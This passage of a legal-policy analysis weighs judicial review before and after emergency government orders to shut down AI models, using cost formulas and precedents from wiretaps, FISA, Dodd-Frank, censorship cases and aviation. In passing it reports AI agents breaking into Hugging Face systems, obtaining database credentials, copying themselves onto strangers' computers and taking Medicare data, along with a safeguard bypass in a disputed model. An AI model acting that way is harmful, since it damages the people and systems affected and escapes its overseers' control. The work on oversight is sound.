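
| | A mistake would last 432 hours | A mistake would last 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge takes 6 hours | Saves $302m, costs $9m: ask first | Saves $33.6m, costs $9m: ask first |
| Judge takes 72 hours | Saves $302m, costs $108m: ask first | Saves $33.6m, costs $108m: act first |

The same inequality can be rearranged so that the two times stand on one side:

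R / T < s × ((1 − p) / p) × (C / H).

With these figures the right-hand side is about 0.47, so an official should ask first if the judge needs less than 47 percent of the time that a mistake would last. That limit is about 202 hours in the left column of the table and 22 in the right. The rearranged form also requires no dollar figure for either harm, only an estimate of how many times worse one is than the other.

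T runs until customers have the system back, so it depends largely on how quickly a court reviews the order after the shutdown. If a court can lift a mistaken order within two days, prior review can save at most two days of wrongful shutdown, and it isn't worth waiting three days for a judge's approval. Faster later review therefore weakens the case for prior review. But the ruling has to be quick as well as the hearing. If the judge hears the company on the second day and rules on the eighteenth, T is still 432 hours.

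H covers only harm that an order could still prevent. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach just over twelve weeks after the agent had taken the data. Unless the agent was still active, an emergency order would have prevented almost no harm, so waiting for a judge would have made little difference.

### Growing harm, mistaken judges and unknown odds

The basic formula assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate, but an AI system that copies itself or recruits others may do more damage each hour than the last. Suppose the hourly harm in the invented example starts at $5 million and doubles every 12 hours. The expected cost of a six-hour wait rises only from $9 million to about $11 million, but the cost of a 72-hour wait rises from $108 million to about $1.6 billion. Waiting for a court that takes 72 hours would then not be worthwhile even if a mistaken shutdown lasted 18 days.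 Trading losses can build up in minutes, so even six hours is far too long for harm of that kind.

The attack on Hugging Face did not grow so steadily. By noze's daily count, 7,677 of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions fell on 11 July, more than on the next two days together. But the number of actions is a poor measure of damage. On 12 July the agents took half as many actions as the day before, yet they obtained credentials for production databases. An official watching the activity fall might have wrongly concluded that there was time to wait for a judge.

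Irreversible harm needs a separate term because a single event can outweigh many hours of ordinary damage. In the earlier example, where the judge takes six hours and a mistaken shutdown lasts 48, asking first saved $33.6 million and cost $9 million. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that, if the threat is real, something worth $10 billion is lost for good during those six hours. That raises the expected cost of waiting by $30 million, to $39 million, and acting first becomes the better choice. A mistaken shutdown can also do lasting damage, as one may have done to the drilling companies in the Gulf of Mexico. In that case C × T is too low, because the losses continue after the order ends.

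Judges can also wrongly refuse justified orders, which lets the harm continue until the official comes back with better evidence or wins on appeal. In the same example, if a judge refuses one justified order in ten, prior review does more harm than good once a wrongful refusal prolongs the harm by about 164 hours, or roughly a week. A sceptical judge will stop more mistaken orders but also refuse more justified ones. A very deferential judge will approve too many mistaken orders. If the judge would stop fewer than about 13 percent of them, even a six-hour review does more harm than good.

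The chance that a threat is real is usually the least certain figure. Officials and Anthropic could not agree on whether the Fable bypass was dangerous at all, and no record of past cases existed from which to calculate the odds. It helps to turn the question round and ask how probable the threat would have to be before acting first made sense. With the other invented figures unchanged, these are the thresholds:

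| | A mistake would last 432 hours | A mistake would last 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge takes 6 hours | 94 percent | 62 percent |
| Judge takes 72 hours | 55 percent | 12 percent |

Advisers whose estimates range from 20 to 50 percent should all favour asking first if a judge would rule within six hours, and acting first if a ruling would take 72 hours and a mistaken shutdown would last 48. Their disagreement matters only when their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acting first. An official who makes the estimate and wants to avoid a judge has an incentive to overstate the danger, and nobody outside the agency will see the figures until after the order takes effect.

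Some losses do not belong in this calculation. Deaths can be included only if someone puts a price on them, and an official may reasonably refuse to weigh a probable death against lost revenue. Rights raise the same problem, but on the side of waiting for a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The Court did not ask how much money the ban would cost the cinema. Where an AI order restricts speech, a judge might insist on similar protection even if waiting were expected to do more harm than it prevented.

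## Getting a judge's approval within hours

The faster a judge can answer, the stronger the case for seeking approval before a shutdown. US law already has several procedures that let officials get an answer within hours or days, or act at once and apply for approval soon afterwards. None was meant for AI, but a legislature could adapt any of them. They differ most in what happens if the judge does not answer.

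| Procedure | Who applies | What the applicant must show | Time limit | If the judge does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Anyone bringing a lawsuit, including the government | Immediate, irreparable injury before the other side can respond | None for the judge; a one-sided order lasts up to 14 days | No order |
| Emergency wiretap | Specially designated investigators | An emergency, and grounds for an ordinary wiretap order | Apply within 48 hours of starting | The wiretap can continue |
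| Emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance | The Attorney General | An emergency, and facts that would support an ordinary order | Tell a judge at once; apply within 7 days | Surveillance ends after 7 days |
| Warrant to remove malicious software | Federal investigators | Probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the computers hold evidence or tools of a crime | None for the judge | No removal |
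| Seizure of a failing financial company | The Treasury Secretary | The company is failing, and is a financial company | 24 hours for the judge | Automatic approval |

### Restraining orders and duty judges

A government lawyer who wants a temporary restraining order must seek it as part of a lawsuit. In its 2011 case against the Coreflood botnet, the government relied on laws that let it sue to stop fraud and illegal interception of communications. An official who fears an AI model but cannot identify a similar legal violation may have no grounds to sue, even in an emergency.

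Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 65*, a judge can act without hearing the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that irreparable injury would occur before the other side could be heard. The lawyer seeking the order must also describe any attempt to contact the other side and explain why the judge should not wait. The order must state the hour it was issued and why it was issued without notice, according to *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* (2013). The company can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice or less. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the hearing on a longer injunction takes priority over almost all the court's other business.

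Courts handle requests at night and on weekends by keeping a judge on duty. In the federal trial court in Manhattan, for example, judges take turns in "Part I", which deals with emergencies. Federal magistrate judges, who handle most warrants, can approve them by telephone.

Under Rule 65, an order binds only the parties, their staff and agents, and people acting in concert with them, and only once they have actual notice. A cloud company that just rents computers to the developer might fall outside that group, so the government should name it in the suit. The rule also requires a private applicant to deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*), so a developer that wins at the later hearing would have no deposit to claim against.

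### Surveillance that starts before a judge approves it

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, investigators can start a wiretap without an order if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, or if a conspiracy threatens national security or involves organised crime. They must apply to a judge within 48 hours, but the judge has no deadline for ruling. The wiretap ends when investigators get what they were looking for or when the judge refuses, so it may keep running for as long as the judge takes to answer.

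The law on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, closes this gap. Under *18 USC 3125*, use of the device must stop unless a judge approves it within 48 hours of installation. A judge's delay therefore helps the target of a pen register, whereas in a wiretap case it helps the government.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a similar cut-off. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General must inform a special-court judge when authorising emergency surveillance, and the surveillance ends after seven days unless a judge has approved it. The original act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), allowed only 24 hours to apply. For some emergency wiretaps, the D.C. Code requires investigators to begin the application within 12 hours and complete it within 72. A two-stage deadline like this would suit an AI emergency, because an official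 could send a judge a short notice the same day and the technical evidence later.

If Congress had put a seven-day limit of this kind on the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the order would have lapsed on 19 June unless a judge had approved it. The Commerce Department withdrew it 11 days later.

Surveillance law also penalises officials who start without good grounds. If the judge refuses an emergency wiretap, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, so they generally can't be used as evidence. The judge must also have the people named in the application notified of it, normally within 90 days. A wrongful AI shutdown produces no evidence to exclude, so a legislature would need a different penalty, such as compensation or a ban on reissuing the order without new facts.

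### Warrants that cover many computers

In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March, and it and others then published tools for cleaning the servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). Hundreds of web shells were still in place at the end of the month. The Washington Times (2021) reported that a magistrate in Houston authorised the FBI to remove them. The government announced the operation on 13 April.

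The FBI did not warn the servers' owners or ask for their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. It tried to notify them by email afterwards. The operation removed only one hacking group's web shells, each of which the FBI could identify by its exact location on the server. It did not repair the underlying flaws or look for other malicious software.

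An AI agent that had copied itself onto strangers' computers would pose a similar problem, because officials could not serve an order on every owner in time. But a copy might be mixed in with programs and data that the owner needs, and a judge would have to consider how reliably the FBI could tell them apart. A warrant is also a poor legal basis for withdrawing a commercial model, because federal warrants mainly cover evidence of crime and property used to commit it, and a company that sells a model with a safety flaw has not necessarily committed a crime.

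### Twenty-four hours to seize a financial company

The most complete example of court review within a day comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Title II of the act, codified in *Title 12* of the U.S. Code, lets the Treasury Secretary hand a failing financial company to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for liquidation. Normally, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors must first recommend it. Unless the company's directors consent, the Secretary must then petition the federal trial court in Washington for approval.

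The company gets notice and a hearing, but the proceedings are secret, presumably because news of them could start a run on the company. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison.

The judge decides whether the Secretary was arbitrary and capricious in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of it. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve must also assess whether the company's collapse would damage the wider economy and whether a private rescue is likely, but the judge does not review either assessment. If the judge refuses the petition, the Secretary can correct it and file again immediately. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically. The company can appeal, but no court may suspend the seizure during the appeal.

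Treasury secretaries appear never to have used this procedure, so nobody knows how well a judge would cope with a large company's accounts in a day. The procedure does show that a legislature can give the company a hearing without giving up speed. The automatic approval and the ban on stays are harder to justify for AI, because engineers can usually switch a model back on. With a bank, a stay could do more harm than good because customers and trading partners may never return once liquidation begins.

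### When an order restricts speech

If a model's output is protected speech, an order banning it may be a prior restraint, which is a government ban on speech before a court has found it unlawful. US courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, just as it protects what they produce with other tools. They think it probably does not protect the model's weights, which instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question.

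Mark and Scher distinguish outright bans on publication from licensing systems. To justify a ban, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Licensing is easier to defend if its standards are clear, its decisions are prompt and open to court review, and the government bears the burden of proof. A rule may not need those safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning it does not depend on what anyone is communicating.

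An emergency order could fall into any of these groups. A developer would have a weak speech claim against an order to stop an agent from breaking into other people's computers, and a stronger one against an order to withdraw a chatbot because of what it tells people. The order against Fable 5 would have been a difficult case, because officials feared hacking but their order also stopped lawyers from drafting documents. Mark and Scher concede that speech is hard to separate from conduct when a model's text can trigger actions by other software.

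The main precedent on procedure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland had convicted a Baltimore exhibitor of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, though it conceded that they would have approved it. The censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film they rejected had to sue while the ban stayed in force. In the one reported case with dates, the first court ruling took four months.

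The Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for film censorship:

- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any restraint before the ruling must be as brief as possible and only preserve the status quo.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court set no number of days, but it pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books that provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their cases and a ruling within two days of the hearing. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court found that 50 to 57 days of review by a city's censors was too long when no prompt court ruling would follow.

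Under *Freedman*, only a judge who has heard both sides can impose a lasting ban on speech. Approval from a judge who has heard only one side could support an AI order for a few days at most. The Dodd-Frank procedure would probably fail this test, because a ban could become final without a judge's decision, and because a judge who did review it would ask only whether the official acted arbitrarily, without requiring the official to prove the case.

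The status quo condition is hard for an AI shutdown order to meet, because withdrawing a model that millions of people already use changes the status quo, while a temporary ban on an unreleased film preserves it. A court could for that reason require review before the shutdown, at least when the order concerns what the model writes.

### France's one-hour removal rule

France tried to set an even shorter deadline. A 2020 bill against online hate, the Avia law, would have given websites one hour to remove terrorist content and child sexual abuse images after an official request, and 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech that any user reported. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck out these duties before the president signed the bill.

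The Council accepted that the government could restrict such material but objected to the procedure. Paragraph 7 of the ruling, in the translation published by former Member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer, explains that officials alone decided what was illegal, that a challenge did not suspend their request, and that an hour was too short to get a court decision before complying. A website that missed the deadline risked a large fine, and its operator risked prison. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary gives the same reasons.

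The one-hour deadline came back in 2021 in an EU regulation on terrorist content. France then passed a law to apply it and speed up court review. A website has 48 hours after receiving a removal order to ask an administrative court to annul it, according to the text adopted by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The court then has 72 hours to rule. An independent reviewer also sees every order and can take an improper one to court, according to the Sénat, the upper house. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law in its *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022*.

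The second law still requires the website to obey before any judge rules, but the website can get a ruling within five days. This suggests that fast review afterward can make up for the lack of review beforehand, even where speech is at stake. The comparison is imperfect because the second law applied a binding EU regulation, which probably made the Council more willing to accept it. Removing one post is also a much smaller restriction than shutting down a model. An appeal may also take much longer than the first ruling. The Sénat wanted a special fast route because ordinary administrative appeals took ten months on average.

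### Whether a hurried judge adds anything

A judge who hears only from the government, and for only an hour, may do little more than lend authority to the government's order. Most of the evidence for this objection comes from surveillance courts. Judges refused none of the 4,148 wiretaps that US authorities requested in 2015 (The Washington Times, 2016). The FISA court turned down only 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, but then refused 26 in full in 2017 alone (The Washington Times, 2018).

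Judges also seem to approve wiretaps for as long as the law allows. A first order can last at most 30 days, and the average first order in 2025 was for 30 days, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. If an AI law let judges approve shutdowns for up to 14 days, most approvals might well be for 14 days.

But the approval rate depends on whether drafts or final applications are counted. The FISA court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead and changes or withdraws it if the court objects. Of 257 drafts, including some for physical searches, the court granted 157 as proposed (61 percent), modified 82 (32 percent), denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

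These figures suggest that the court does more than its final approvals show, though some of the changes may have been minor. They are less reassuring about emergencies, because much of the court's influence comes from the seven days of questions, which its rules waive after an emergency authorisation. The department's figures do not separate emergency applications from the rest.

A low refusal rate also does not show how many mistaken requests a judge catches, since officials who expect scrutiny may bring only strong cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 26 of the 257 drafts were mistaken and that every denial was of a mistaken draft. With three full denials, the court would have stopped about 12 percent of the mistakes, slightly below the 13 percent at which a six-hour review broke even in the earlier example. Counting partial denials too would raise the figure to 69 percent.

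A more serious problem is that a judge who hears only one side cannot easily notice what that side has left out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four FISA applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Judges had approved all four. By contrast, when someone argued against the film censors from *Freedman*, Maryland's highest court overturned the censors' decision in every reported case. Exhibitors with weak cases may not have appealed, so that record may exaggerate how often the censors were wrong.

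The simplest remedy is to let the developer speak at the hearing. A wiretap must be kept secret from its target, but an AI company can usually join a call within the hour, and its engineers may know things the government does not. A one-sided hearing makes sense mainly when a warning would help someone hide copies of a model or speed up an attack.

When secrecy is necessary, a special advocate can argue against the government. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers to represent people excluded from secret hearings, though the lawyers generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with them. Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to appoint outside advisers, some for their technical knowledge. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of these appointments each year, but that number doesn't show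 whether the advisers changed any rulings. In an AI case, an advocate would also help customers such as hospitals, which would rarely hear of the request in time to object.

Few judges can assess a model's test results, so standing technical advisers would also help. In the Fable dispute, an adviser with access to Amazon's report could have tried the same tasks on weaker models, perhaps within hours, and told the judge whether Anthropic's comparison was right. No study appears to have tested whether such advisers improve emergency rulings. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies or have invested in them, so a court would need to check for conflicts of interest before an emergency.

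### What a legislature has to decide

The standard of proof should depend on how much the order would cost if it were wrong. In the earlier notation, p is the chance that the threat is real, H the hourly harm if it is, and C the hourly cost of a mistaken shutdown. An extra hour of shutdown is worthwhile when p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H).

With the earlier invented figures of $5 million for H and $2 million for C, the judge should approve the order if the threat is at least 29 percent likely. That threshold is close to probable cause, which does not require better-than-even odds. If hospitals and utilities depended on the model and a mistake cost $20 million an hour, the threshold would be 80 percent. If disabling one capability would stop the harm and a mistake cost only $500,000 an hour, the threshold would be 9 percent. A single standard would therefore be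 too strict for narrow orders or too lax for broad ones. The standard can also rise from probable cause for the first two days to more likely than not after a full hearing, because both sides will have had time to gather evidence. If the order restricts protected speech, *Freedman* puts the burden on the government regardless of the formula's result.

The pen-register rule is the best starting point for deciding what happens when a judge does not rule in time. The official can act at once, but the order lapses after 48 hours unless a judge has approved it. This gives the government a reason to file quickly and clearly. A harmful system could come back online because a judge was ill or overwhelmed, but having a second judge on standby would address that risk more safely than automatic approval.

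The legislature must also choose the court. A single designated court would gain experience and could prepare its procedures, as Dodd-Frank required the Washington court to do within six months. But judges who hear the same officials repeatedly may come to trust them too much. A rota of trained judges from several courts would reduce that risk, but the judges would have less expertise. Ordinary local magistrates, who approve some public-health orders in England, would be easy to reach but would probably know little about AI.

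Much of the work could happen before any emergency. A developer could file a containment plan that lists whom to call at any hour, how to disable each capability, which customers need a backup and how long each step takes. In an emergency, the judge would then decide only whether the danger was real and whether the order followed the plan. *Freedman* is a loose precedent, since the Court suggested that exhibitors might submit films early enough to settle any dispute before opening night.

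Federal judges generally cannot approve such a plan, because the Constitution limits them to deciding actual disputes. An agency would have to approve it, and the developer or its customers could then challenge that approval in court at ordinary speed. The plan would need updating with each new model. It would also be useless while nobody knew whose system was causing the harm, as in the first days after the attack on Hugging Face.

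## Acting first and holding the hearing afterwards

When there is no time to ask a judge, an official can take summary action and give the company its hearing later. The US Constitution limits this power because it bars the government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing beforehand. Courts make an exception for emergencies, and one of the leading cases on that exception concerned 47 barrels of poultry.

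### Poultry, vitamins and coal

On 2 October 1906, Chicago health officials went to a cold-storage warehouse and demanded barrels that they said held rotten meat. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food at once, without a hearing. When the warehouse company refused, the officials stopped all goods from entering or leaving the building, whose contents were worth about $2 million.

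In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let city inspectors seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The Court reasoned that the inspectors' opinion was not final, because the owner could sue them afterwards and they would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The company objected that there was no emergency, since the poultry would have kept for three months. The Court replied that someone would have had to guard the barrels in the meantime, perhaps without success, and that legislators could largely decide whether a hearing should come first.

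The justices were much more critical of the closure of the whole warehouse, which seemed to them arbitrary and indefensible, but the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. Withdrawing an entire AI model because of one bypass is open to a similar objection.

Suing after the shutdown is also a weaker safeguard now than it was in 1908. Federal law bars most claims for damages over official decisions that involve judgement, so a developer that defeated a federal shutdown order would usually get its model back but not its lost revenue.

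The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), where the product was harmless. Nutrilite was a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins. Officials thought its sales booklet misled buyers, and between September and December 1948 they seized shipments eleven times, filing a separate lawsuit each time. The distributor wanted a hearing before any more seizures.

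The Court refused. It compared the officials' finding to a grand jury's indictment, which can badly damage a person's reputation but only begins a case. The distributor would get a full hearing in the lawsuits and could combine them into a single trial. Where only property was at stake, a hearing and a court decision "at some stage" were enough.

Justice Jackson dissented because the trial court had found, largely on undisputed evidence, that officials brought multiple suits to harass the company and hurt its business before any trial. The majority did not address that finding. An agency could use the same tactic against an AI developer by issuing a series of orders, each against a different product.

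The closest precedent for an AI shutdown concerns coal mines. In 1972 a dam made of mining waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people. Congress later told the Interior Secretary to halt a surface mine at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. A trial judge blocked these orders, partly because three of them against one company had been overturned on appeal. He also ruled that the Secretary would have to answer a mine's request for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the law allowed.

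In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the district judge on both points. It found the law's definition of danger specific enough: a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix it. It took the three overturned orders as evidence that the appeals worked, though a "pattern of abuse" might have changed its view. On the 24-hour deadline, it said nobody had shown that five days was generally unreasonable or that the agency could respond any faster.

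The mining law also made a closure order lapse after 30 days unless there was a public hearing at or near the mine. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, set no expiry date and no deadline for answering a request for relief, and it did not define the danger that would justify keeping the models offline.

### The balancing test

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the test that judges now use to decide how much procedure due process requires. The government had stopped a man's disability benefits, and he argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

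- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard

The man lost, even though a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. If that decision went his way, he would receive all the missed payments, and he could seek other public assistance in the meantime. The Court had required a hearing first for people on welfare, who might have nothing to live on while they waited.

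These factors roughly match those in the earlier rule for choosing between prior and later review, which were the harm from a mistaken shutdown, the chance of a mistake and the harm from waiting. But judges do not put numbers on the factors, and they assess how a procedure works in general, not whether it went wrong in one case.

A developer must first show that it has lost property. A licence holder can do this easily, because courts generally treat a licence as property when officials can withdraw it only for cause. A developer without one would point to its contracts, its goodwill and the model itself. The government could reply that simply being in business is not property, as the Supreme Court said in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), and that nobody has a vested right to export. The first argument looks weak in a case about a domestic shutdown, since the Court in *Hodel*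 treated a halt to mining as a loss of property. The second would be more serious in a case like Anthropic's.

If the developer gets past that point, the private interest is large. Revenue lost during a shutdown can't be repaid later as missed benefits can, and customers may move to a competitor permanently. Courts may not count the customers' own losses at all. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval for public funding, because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A hospital that loses access to a model because of a shutdown order would probably have no right to a hearing either.

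The risk of error depends on the evidence behind the order. If server logs show an agent deleting files at that moment, there is little to dispute. In other cases, as in the dispute over Fable 5, the official relies on a prediction of what users might do with a bypass. Informed people can disagree about such a prediction, and hearing the developer first is more likely to expose a mistake.

The government's interest in public safety is very strong when harm is under way, but it does not justify skipping a safeguard that takes almost no time. Officials had apparently spent hours talking to Anthropic before they sent the letter, so they could probably have shown the company their technical evidence as well.

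A court would therefore probably allow a shutdown without a prior hearing if officials had credible evidence of immediate danger. It would be more likely to object if they had time to hear the company and chose not to, or if the company had no quick way to contest the order afterwards.

### How soon is prompt?

The U.S. Supreme Court has never set a deadline in days for the prompt hearing that must follow summary action. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) and *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), officials suspended someone first and offered a hearing later.

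| | Suspension | Hearing | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barchi* | Horse trainer, 15 days | No deadline | Up to 30 days after the hearing | Unconstitutional |
| *Mackey* | Driver, 90 days | Same day | 1 to 2 days by the state's account, 7 to 10 by the driver's | Upheld |
| *Mallen* | Bank president, until his criminal case ended | Within 30 days of his request | Within 60 days of the hearing | Upheld |

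In *Barry v. Barchi*, John Barchi's horse finished second in a New York race and then tested positive for a drug. Barchi said he knew nothing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported him. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the drug test was enough for the state to suspend him before a hearing. But it objected that he was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything, and that the state had given no reason for delay once the suspension began. Four justices went further in a partial concurrence, saying that the full hearing must come before the suspension or immediately after it, while the harm is still avoidable.

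Massachusetts suspended Donald Montrym's licence because he refused a breath test after a collision. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a driver could request a hearing at a registry office the same day, and that the suspension rested on simple facts the police had seen themselves. The dissenters answered that the driver had also seen the events and might remember them differently. They added that a later hearing can shorten a wrongful suspension but cannot undo the part already served, which is also true of a wrongful AI shutdown.

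The bank president, Mallen, faced a possible wait of 90 days, but a grand jury had already found probable cause to charge him with making false statements. That independent finding made a baseless suspension unlikely. The U.S. Supreme Court was also concerned that if the agency had to decide quickly and was still in doubt, it might leave the suspension in place. Mallen's hearing would have taken place 19 days after he asked for it if he had not gone to court first.

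In the three cases, the permissible delay depends on how much of the penalty the person will suffer before the decision and how reliable the initial evidence is. A court would probably allow a longer delay before the hearing for an AI shutdown based on a finding confirmed by independent experts than for one based on a competitor's complaint. For a widely used commercial model, a few days seems a reasonable target and several weeks would be hard to defend, though no court has decided the question.

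A legislature should not copy the *Mallen* limits. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so an agency with 30 days to hold a hearing could have kept both models offline the whole time without hearing Anthropic. Officials willing to give up the restriction can also avoid a hearing by ending the order shortly beforehand. A deadline of a few days would greatly reduce how long they could restrict a model without a hearing.

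The agency that acted, rather than a court, can hold the hearing. The registry heard Massachusetts drivers, and the FDIC would have heard Mallen's challenge to its own order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company likewise asks the official who issued the order to reconsider it. That official may correct an honest factual mistake quickly, but has already taken a position and may be reluctant to abandon it.

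### The emergency exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act

Federal agencies must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which has two exceptions for urgent cases. Each exception lets an agency skip a procedural step when using a power it already has, but neither creates a power to shut anything down.

The good-cause exception applies to rules. It lets an agency skip the usual public consultation if it has good cause to find that consultation would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish its reasons with the rule. It can also use good cause to put the rule into effect at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days.

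Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, but they accept it more readily when lives are at risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the government adopted a rule, without prior comment, that revoked pilots' certificates if security officials considered them a threat. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's reasons for skipping comment in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court refused to apply the exception to an emissions rule that would have helped a single engine maker, because the only emergency was that company's failure to meet a standard it had known about for years.

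The exception would matter if an agency ordered every AI developer to disable a dangerous capability. It would matter much less for an order to one company, because such an order is usually not a rule. The act generally doesn't require a hearing before an order to one company unless another statute does, so the developer would have to rely mainly on the Constitution to demand one. Rules that involve a military or foreign-affairs function are exempt from public comment even without the exception, and an agency might well argue that an order about a frontier model involves such a function.

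The other exception concerns licences. Under section 558(c), an agency that wants to suspend or withdraw a licence must first give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

The act defines a licence to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. But a US developer does not need federal permission to release an AI model, so an agency has no licence to suspend. Anthropic did not yet hold the export licence that the Commerce Department demanded. Section 558(c) could still apply where AI is part of a product that needs approval, such as an aircraft or a medical device.

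A law that required frontier models to have licences would give officials something to suspend in an emergency. It would also give developers a right to notice in ordinary cases and make it easier for them to show that a suspension took their property. But licensing has major drawbacks, and an emergency power does not require it, because Congress can authorise an agency to stop an unlicensed activity directly.

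### The aviation timetable

Aviation has the most developed federal timetable for summary action. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot, an airline or an aircraft. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. Normally the appeal itself suspends the order, so the holder can keep flying until the Board decides. In an emergency, the procedure is different:

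1. The FAA tells the Board that safety requires the order to take effect immediately.
2. The holder has 48 hours from receiving the order to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency.
3. The Board must rule on that request within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order is suspended while the appeal continues.
4. The Board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of its filing.

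After that, the holder can go to court. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the Board or a court suspends it.

The timetable lets the Board decide within a week whether an order is urgent and take longer over the disputed facts. These are separate questions, because an airline may have broken a maintenance rule without being so dangerous that its aircraft must stop flying immediately. An AI tribunal could likewise decide within days whether a model was too dangerous to run during the case, then spend the following weeks on how serious the bypass was.

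Under this timetable, Anthropic would have had until the evening of 14 June to request a review of the order of 12 June 2026, and a ruling on the emergency would have been due no later than 19 June. If Anthropic had appealed on the first day, a final decision would have been due by 11 August. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, so only the ruling on the emergency would have been due before the withdrawal.

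Suppose this kind of review reliably ended mistaken shutdowns after seven days. With the invented figures used earlier, asking a judge first would then be worthwhile only if the judge could answer within about 78 hours, instead of 202.

The word "reliably" is a large assumption. For years, the Board's rules required judges reviewing an emergency to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true. Under that approach, a developer could dispute the urgency of the alleged danger but not its existence. In the Fable dispute, the two sides disagreed about the facts themselves. An AI version of the procedure would need to let the developer present at least some technical evidence in the first week.

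The legal threshold for summary action is also loose. In *Hodel*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier appeals-court decision upholding summary action under an aviation law that required only an "emergency requiring immediate action" for air safety. The justices thought the mining law's definition was, if anything, more precise.

The timetable also does not cover every aviation emergency. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX through a general emergency order under other provisions instead of suspending anyone's certificate, so airlines could not use the 48-hour petition. If Congress gave AI developers a fast appeal against one type of order, it would need to extend that appeal to the alternative orders too, or officials could avoid it by using a different power.

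### Cruise in California

California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after an accident in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

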